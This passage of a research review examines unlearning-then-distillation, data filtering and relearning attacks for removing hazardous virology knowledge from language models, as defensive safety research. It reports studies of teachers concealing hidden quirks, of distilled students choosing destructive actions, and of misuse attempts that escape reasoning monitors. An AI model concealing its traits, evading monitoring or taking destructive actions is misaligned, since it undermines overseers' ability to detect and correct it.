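Learning changed the teacher's outputs on that text by $J\ell$, and suppression changed them by $Js$. If suppression reversed the change from learning, then $Js = -J\ell$ and the student learns nothing. If suppression left those outputs alone, then $Js = 0$ and the student moves towards the skill as if nobody had suppressed it. The theorem guarantees only that the student moves towards the sum of the two changes, so it allows both results.

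Suppose a model has three weights, $u$, $v$ and $w$, all zero in the ancestor. It answers questions about the skill with $u+w$ and continues word lists with $u+v$. Learning the skill raises $u$ and $w$ by 0.1 each, so the skill answer becomes 0.2 and the word-list answer 0.1. The developer then suppresses the skill by lowering $w$ by 0.2. The teacher's skill answer returns to 0, but its word-list answer is still 0.1. The student starts as a copy of the ancestor and trains to match the teacher's word-list answer. This raises $u$ and $v$ to 0.05 each, so the student's skill answer becomes 0.05, a quarter of the teacher's before suppression.

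The same conclusion holds for large steps if the teachers' outputs match exactly, because students with the same starting weights then end up identical. If someone suppressed the random function in Dubiński's teacher without changing the teacher's probabilities on the word lists, the student would still score 0.38.

Real unlearning changes those probabilities somewhat. However, GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU all include a term that protects the model's behaviour on harmless text, and the better that term works, the more of the signal could remain. If Roger is right that RMU hardly changes a model's probabilities on harmless text, the signal would probably remain. But the signal is faint, so even small changes from unlearning might mask it.

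Nobody appears to have tested this case directly, and the closest work concerns behaviour. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used 14 teachers with hidden quirks that they seldom admitted when questioned. Under three system prompts, the teachers confessed in about 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, while students distilled from them confessed in about 16%, 40% and 65%. Distilling from a teacher without a quirk did not produce such confessions. The student figures are somewhat inflated because they use each student's best result over several points in training. Even so, the teachers' secrecy seems to have passed on less well than the quirks, roughly as in the three-weight example.

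A student could also acquire a skill without showing it, so a test of its answers alone could miss what it had inherited. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, passed a preference for owls through ten generations of students, each trained on number lists from the one before. With the usual system prompt, the tenth generation mentioned owls in 21.1% of its answers. Without the prompt it never did, but its activations were still shifted in the direction associated with owls. Adding that shift to the original model made it mention owls even without the prompt.

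The random function would suit a direct test because no base model could have learned it already. Researchers would train a copy of a model on the function, suppress the function, and distill the copy into the original model using filtered word lists and soft labels. They would compare this student with one distilled from the same teacher before suppression, and with one whose teacher went through the same unlearning but was never trained on the function. Each student would need both an ordinary test and a relearning attack.

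Most hazardous knowledge enters a model during pretraining, so the base model already has it and this case does not arise. It could arise if a developer filtered virology out of the pretraining data, fine-tuned one copy for medical research, suppressed the virology that copy had learned, and then used it to teach other models. A company might also fine-tune a model on customer records, make it unlearn them on request, and keep using it as a teacher. The experiments so far give more reason to worry about the virology skills than about individual records.

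**A student from a different family.** The theorem makes no prediction here either. Tang and colleagues found that preferences can pass between families, though usually only weakly. The only direct evidence on skills is the failure with Nemotron, which used hard labels and a student with no skill to strengthen. The evidence on unsafe tendencies is mixed. When Dang and colleagues trained three Qwen students on a Llama teacher's plans, two chose destructive actions in over 35% of trials and the third in only 3.6%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen.

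A student from another family probably already has knowledge of the hazardous subject if its developers trained it on unfiltered web text. If they filtered that text, the greater risk is probably soft labels on material close to the subject.

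## Using distillation to produce a model without hazardous knowledge

Suppose a company has a large model that knows dangerous virology and wants to release a smaller one that doesn't. It has to prepare a teacher, choose the text and labels, and decide which weights the student starts from. Each decision affects which routes the knowledge could take to the student. The company then has to test the student, because most of the evidence behind these decisions comes from small models and harmless subjects.

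### Preparing the teacher

The company begins by unlearning virology in the large model. MaxEnt is a reasonable method to try first, since it did less damage than RMU in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic tests.

Teaching the model false virology may not be a stronger option. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried something similar while pretraining models on filtered text. They had a language model rewrite biology papers with false content, subtly in one version and drastically in another, and mixed the results into the last phase of training. The false papers seemed to make the models slightly slower to learn the real biology afterwards, but often raised their scores on a test of dangerous biology. The team suspects the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess the answers better.

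After unlearning, the company should test the teacher on virology itself. A model can look knowledgeable on multiple-choice tests without knowing any biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the biology questions of WMDP. They built two harder versions, one that leaves out the questions three language models could answer from the options alone and one that hides the options. Because a student trains on text, the company also needs to look at the teacher's predictions on papers, forum posts, lab notes and translations about virology.

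The company should also test the teacher on harmless text close to the subject, such as passages on vaccine production and hospital hygiene, because unlearning may have left the original probabilities in place there. It could find the positions where the original model gives a dangerous term a noticeable probability and check how far unlearning has lowered it. Suppose the average probability of such terms is 4% in the original model, 1.5% in the unlearned teacher and 0.1% in a model that never learned virology. Unlearning has then removed about 64% of the excess, but the teacher still gives the terms fifteen times the probability that the model without virology does, and the student will train on that difference.

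A model without the hazardous knowledge is hard to find for this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues released models with 6.9 billion parameters, pretrained with and without filtering for dangerous biology, which could roughly indicate the right level. If the teacher fails, the company can add the passages it failed on to the unlearning examples, though the teacher may then lose some knowledge of vaccines. Before the full run, the company can also test the teacher by distilling it into a small student or a lightly damaged copy.

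### Choosing the text

The distillation text can be the company's ordinary pretraining text if the loss has no ground-truth term. Filtering virology out of that text adds a second layer of protection. The teacher may still respond with noise to a virology document that the filter misses, and the filter may remove one that the teacher wouldn't recognize. The second layer helps only if the filter and the teacher make different mistakes, so the company shouldn't train the filter on the same few examples that it used for unlearning.

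Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, pretrained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. They filtered the data to try to keep the models from learning medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while letting them learn biology. They flagged individual tokens as well as whole documents, because a model can learn from a few phrases in an otherwise harmless page. GPT-2, for example, picked up some French from short French phrases in English documents.

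A developer can handle flagged tokens in two ways. With masking, the model reads the token but is not trained to predict it. With removal, a placeholder replaces the token, so the model never sees it. In experiments on models trained from text alone, without a teacher, an attacker needed about four times as much medical text to restore the largest model's knowledge after removal as after masking. The same choice comes up in distillation. If a developer only skips the loss on dangerous passages, the student still reads them as context for the harmless text that follows. Replacing them would probably protect better.

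Any data used to train the student after distillation also needs filtering. O'Brien and colleagues followed 500 billion tokens of pretraining with 50 billion tokens that contained more scientific and instructional text, and they filtered both. A company that distilled on filtered text and then fine-tuned the student on unfiltered medical papers could undo much of the effect of filtering.

### Choosing the labels

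The company can train the student on the teacher's full soft labels, only the top K entries of each, or hard labels. The evidence on top-K labels seems contradictory. Deleting small entries kept the memorized lists of Behrens and Zdeborová from reaching the student, but keeping only the top entries could strengthen the transfer of animal preferences in the tests by Tang and colleagues.

This is probably because small entries carried some of the telling information in the lists, while in the animal tests most of it was in the large entries, which truncation kept.

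Both effects can occur in the data center example. If the developer keeps only the intact teacher's ten highest entries and rescales them to add up to 100%, Bergen rises from 30% to 33%. A partly unlearned teacher might instead give Oslo 80%, twenty ordinary words such as "Norway" 0.5% each, Bergen 0.05%, and each of 995 other towns 0.01%. The full label still weakly reveals the secret, because Bergen is five times as likely as any of those towns, but keeping only the ten highest entries removes Bergen.

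Truncating the labels may therefore remove faint traces that unlearning left behind, but it can't make an intact or badly unlearned teacher safe. Before truncating, the company should count how often words from the forget domain appear in the top K entries on harmless text, and compare that count with the count for a model that lacks the hazardous knowledge.

It can also delete listed words from the labels. Tang and colleagues sharply reduced the transfer by deleting 43 animal tokens. A language model could draw up the list, as O'Brien and colleagues used one to extract key terms from 24,453 biology papers for their filter. But a virus protocol consists largely of quantities, temperatures and common laboratory words, and deleting those would ruin the student's knowledge of ordinary biology.

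Hard labels sampled from the teacher are probably the safest choice when the company doubts its unlearning, because a filter can inspect them. But the student then needs much more text to learn the teacher's legitimate abilities, and with millions of examples some faint signals can still get past the filter.

If the company uses soft labels, it should keep the temperature at 1. A higher temperature might speed up training but would also strengthen faint leaks of hazardous knowledge.

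### Choosing the starting weights

Starting the student from random weights is safest, but it makes distillation cost about as much as pretraining. A company that can't afford this could start from a model pretrained on filtered text, such as those that O'Brien and colleagues released. It should then use a teacher from a different family, because a teacher that descends from the student's starting model and later learned virology might pass on some of that knowledge even through unrelated text.

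The table lists some possible pipelines. In every row except the last two, the large model learned virology during pretraining.

| Teacher | Student starts from | Text and labels | Routes left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | Copy of the teacher or of the original model | Any | Starting weights |
| Unlearned | Smaller model pretrained on ordinary web text | Any | Starting weights |
| Unlearned | Damaged or pruned copy of the teacher | Unfiltered text, soft labels | Part of the starting weights, and the teacher's outputs where unlearning is weak |
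| Unlearned | Random weights | Unfiltered text, soft labels and a ground-truth term | The text, and the teacher's outputs where unlearning is weak |
| Unlearned | Random weights | Unfiltered text, soft labels only | The teacher's outputs where unlearning is weak |
| Unlearned | Random weights | Filtered text, soft labels only | Soft labels on harmless text where unlearning is weak, and anything the filter missed |
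| Trained to refuse | Random weights | Unfiltered text, soft labels only | The teacher's outputs on virology and on harmless text |
| Unchanged | Random weights | Filtered text, soft labels only | Soft labels on harmless text, and anything the filter missed |
| Unchanged | Random weights | Text written by the teacher and then filtered, hard labels | Anything the filter missed, and faint signals in very large samples |
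| Pretrained on filtered text | Random weights | Filtered text, any labels | Anything the filters missed |
| Fine-tuned on virology, then unlearned | The ancestor from before the fine-tuning | Unrelated text, soft labels | Unrelated data |

Lee and colleagues cite Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as evidence that developers already distill their models, but they name no developer that unlearns the teacher first. They add that companies typically distill before they fine-tune a model into a chatbot, partly because fine-tuning the smaller model costs less. At that stage the teacher would not yet refuse anything, so the company would have to unlearn the subject in the base model.

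### Testing the student

A student that fails every virology question may still contain virology knowledge. In Rathi and Radford's tests, models unlearned with RMU started with a much higher loss on medical text than models pretrained on filtered data, but the RMU models' loss fell steeply almost as soon as fine-tuning began. The company therefore needs to test the student with a relearning attack and should record how many steps or tokens the student takes to reach a set score.

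Lee and colleagues ran such attacks at ten learning rates but stopped after 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens, twice on all the weights and twice with LoRA, but always at the same learning rate. One attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which is little compute for anyone determined to misuse a model. A good test would combine the long run with the search over learning rates.

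The company should also fine-tune the student on text that contains no virology. If the student's virology improves, it almost certainly had the knowledge already. O'Brien and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to compare their filtered models with one protected by circuit breaking, a method that pushes a model's activations for harmful text away from their original direction. The circuit-breaking model quickly regained its dangerous biology knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

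Relearning from virology text is harder to interpret, because any model learns something from it. As a control, the company needs an oracle that matches the student in size and general ability. Training an oracle can cost as much as training the student, so the company may have to compare smaller versions of both. Deeb and Roger's test, which fine-tunes a model on some facts and then checks it on unrelated ones, needs no oracle, so the company can run it on the full-sized student.

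Suppose the company trains a student and an oracle of the same size as the teacher. It records how many million tokens of virology text each model needs to score 45% on a four-option test, where guessing scores 25%. These numbers are invented.

| Learning rate | Unlearned teacher | Student | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2 | 60 | 75 |
| 0.00005 | 0.5 | 24 | 30 |
| 0.0005 | 3 | Never reaches 45% | 50 |

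An attacker would do best with the middle rate on all three models. At that rate, the student needs 48 times as much text as the teacher and 80% as much as the oracle. The gap between the student and the oracle matters only if it is larger than the normal variation among oracles. If two more oracles, trained from other random seeds, needed 23 and 34 million tokens, the student's 24 million would lie within the normal range, and the test would give no evidence that virology knowledge had survived. Testing at the highest rate alone would have made the student look safer than the oracle, but only because that rate badly damages the student.

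A student may also relearn the removed knowledge slowly because it learns everything slowly. Pruning, damage or a short distillation run can leave it with little general ability, as happened to the most heavily damaged Gemma model in the UNDO tests.

One way to correct for this is to teach both models a harmless subject that neither has seen, such as an invented language. Suppose a damaged student needs 45 million tokens to reach the target in virology and the oracle needs 30 million, so the student looks more resistant. In the invented language, the student needs 30 million tokens to reach a set score and the oracle needs 10 million. The student learns new material at a third of the oracle's speed, so it should need about 90 million tokens to reach the virology target if it starts with no virology. It needs only half that, which suggests that it retained some knowledge of virology.

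This correction is rough, because damage may slow the learning of some subjects more than others. A better comparison would be with an oracle that has the same score on general tests, such as one whose training ended early. The company should also try repairing the student on ordinary text before the attack, as a patient attacker would.

### Defences against subliminal transfer

When a student starts from the same weights as its teacher, it can pick up the teacher's traits from data unrelated to those traits. Several proposed defences, such as removing the trait's steering vector, require the developer to know what the trait is. This is less of a problem for hazardous knowledge than for hidden preferences, because the developer knows which subject it wants to remove.

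Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, keep the student close to its starting model early in training. They fine-tune it on the teacher's sampled outputs and add a KL penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss:

$$L = \mathrm{CE} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{start}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}}\big)$$

Here $p_{\text{start}}$ is the starting model's distribution and $\lambda(t)$ is the weight of the penalty. The weight is 1 during the first of three passes through the data and then falls steadily to zero.

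They tried this on five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using teachers that preferred particular animals. When students were trained on number lists, ordinary fine-tuning raised the probability of naming the teacher's animal by 3.0 percentage points on average, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it by 0.2. When they were trained on the teachers' solutions to GSM8K mathematics problems, the penalty reduced the increase from 3.3 points to 0.9. The students' accuracy on GSM8K still rose by 22.2 points with the penalty, compared with 23.0 without it, though the penalty reduced Llama 3 8B's gain by 7.3 points.

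The penalty worked better early in training than late, probably because a late penalty comes after the student has picked up the preference. In another test, the teacher wrote its solutions in French, and the student learned from them but still answered English questions in English.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights without knowing what it is. The teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes the same starting model on each. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way every time, whereas the skills that the tasks require should vary. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average weight update and $S$ the covariance matrix of the updates, the estimated direction of the trait is

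$$\hat{u} = \frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}$$

For example, suppose four datasets move the weights by 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait's direction, and by 2, 2, 10 and 10 along a perpendicular direction for coding. The average update is 1 along the trait and 6 along coding, so it points mostly towards coding. The variance is 0.01 along the trait and 16 along coding. Dividing each average by its variance gives 100 for the trait and 0.375 for coding, so the estimate points almost exactly at the trait.

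The developer then subtracts the part of the student's update that lies along this direction. Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and ten kinds of task. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine. Subtracting a suitable amount removed the preference without harming the student's performance on the task. When they subtracted several times that amount, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer can use this to find out what the trait is. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait, so the developer has to check what it found.

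These tests covered preferences and a style of answering, and none tried to stop the transfer of a fact or skill that the student lacked. The KL penalty doesn't block all learning, since students still learned mathematics that was visible in the data. It might still block a skill hidden in word lists, as it blocked most of the animal preferences. The method by Egan and colleagues might find a hidden skill if the skill leaked in much the same way through every dataset. But virology that leaked mainly through medical text would vary between datasets, and the method would keep it as a useful ability. One direction may also be too little for a complex skill, since a steering vector captured only part of what Dubiński's student had learned about the random function. For now, starting the student from unrelated weights is a better-supported defence, at least for hard labels on unrelated data.

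### Filtering the pretraining data

A company can also filter virology out of the pretraining data and train a model on the rest, without a teacher. Lee and colleagues consider this impractical at the required scale because someone has to identify all the dangerous text, but later work suggests that the labelling is manageable.

O'Brien and colleagues searched every document for a list of key terms, and about 8% contained enough of them to need a second check by a small classifier. They trained the classifier on 198,184 documents, some labelled by experts and the rest by a language model. The complete filter used less than 1% of the compute used to train the model. The team also trained models with a cruder filter that discarded every flagged document, and found no loss of unrelated abilities in those models.

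Rathi and Radford trained their token classifier on 8.2 million tokens with labels from other models. The classifier was only slightly worse when they gave every token the label of its whole document, so a company may not need fine-grained labels.

| | Unlearn-and-Distill | Document filtering | Token filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Lee and colleagues | O'Brien and colleagues | Rathi and Radford |
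| Labelled data | Less than 0.01% of the pretraining data | 24,453 papers for the key terms, 198,184 documents for the classifier | 8.2 million tokens |
| Compute | Unlearning, then a distillation run as long as pretraining | Pretraining plus less than 1% | Pretraining plus a small fraction |
| Largest model trained from scratch | About 300 million parameters | 6.9 billion | 1.8 billion |
| Relearning attack | 500 steps, up to 8 million tokens | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Until the model matched an unfiltered one |
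| Result | Slower to relearn than the unlearned teacher, in the best cases almost as slow as a filtered model | Withstood over ten times as much fine-tuning as earlier safeguards | Needed 13 times as many tokens as an RMU model |

The results in the last row are not directly comparable because the subjects, models and attacks differ. However, they come from tests of filtering on much larger models and, in one case, with far longer attacks.

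Token filtering also became more effective as models grew. With token filtering, the largest model's loss on medical text was only as good as that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. Document filtering was much less effective, with a loss matching that of an unfiltered model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Distilling unlearned teachers into fresh students might also become more effective with size, but the experiments on this are too small to tell.

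Filtering has its own weakness, which is its sensitivity to labeling errors. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by removing more text, including some harmless text, because larger models learned enough from what remained, but this made the models somewhat worse in general. Distillation from an unlearned teacher could have the same problem if the unlearning misses some virology documents.

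A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents did much worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think token filtering helps because the model can easily distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. A student distilled from a MaxEnt teacher trains on flat distributions instead, so the result may not apply to it.

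A company that hasn't yet trained its large model should probably filter the pretraining data first. It then pays for one pretraining run, and the large model has little virology knowledge to pass on to the smaller models it teaches. A company that already has an unfiltered model, and plans to distill it into a newly initialized student anyway, has more reason to apply unlearning to the large model first.

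O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content. None had explained precisely what they removed, how they removed it or how they evaluated the result.

### Looking up or working out what is missing

Critics of all these methods object that a capable model can recover the missing knowledge without retraining, either by looking up a paper with a search tool or by working it out from ordinary biology.

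O'Brien and colleagues tested the first possibility. They had a language model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models on them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they could read the abstract, even though they had never learned the facts in it. A distilled student with good general ability would probably do the same. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models stopped them from using the abstracts. But when the team also fine-tuned the models on biology papers, every defence failed.

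There is less evidence about reasoning. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous subject from a few examples that a filter misses or a search tool supplies.

Lee's team replies that reasoning about a subject is harder without experience of it, and that no one can deduce some details, such as the security measures at a particular data center. The team also expects a period in which models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but cannot yet infer the removed knowledge. This argument weakens as models get better at reasoning, and it is stronger for arbitrary facts than for laboratory methods, which follow partly from general principles.

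The team also argues that a model without the knowledge has to reason at length or call tools, which makes misuse easier to detect. Rathi and Radford make the same point. A long chain of reasoning about a virus gives a monitoring system much more evidence than a single fluent answer does. A sceptic in the online discussion of the work by Lee's team doubted that this advantage would last, because if a developer keeps stopping such reasoning, the attempts that succeed will be those that escape notice. Monitoring also requires the company to run the model itself, because anyone who downloads the weights can switch it off.

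O'Brien and colleagues add that search tools may give an attacker little extra help, since someone who can search for a paper doesn't need a model to find it. That seems right for finding a paper, but a model might still help a novice understand and apply it. They suggest that a company that keeps its models on its own servers could make use of the weakness by giving trusted users' models access to a database of the removed knowledge and withholding it from everyone else.
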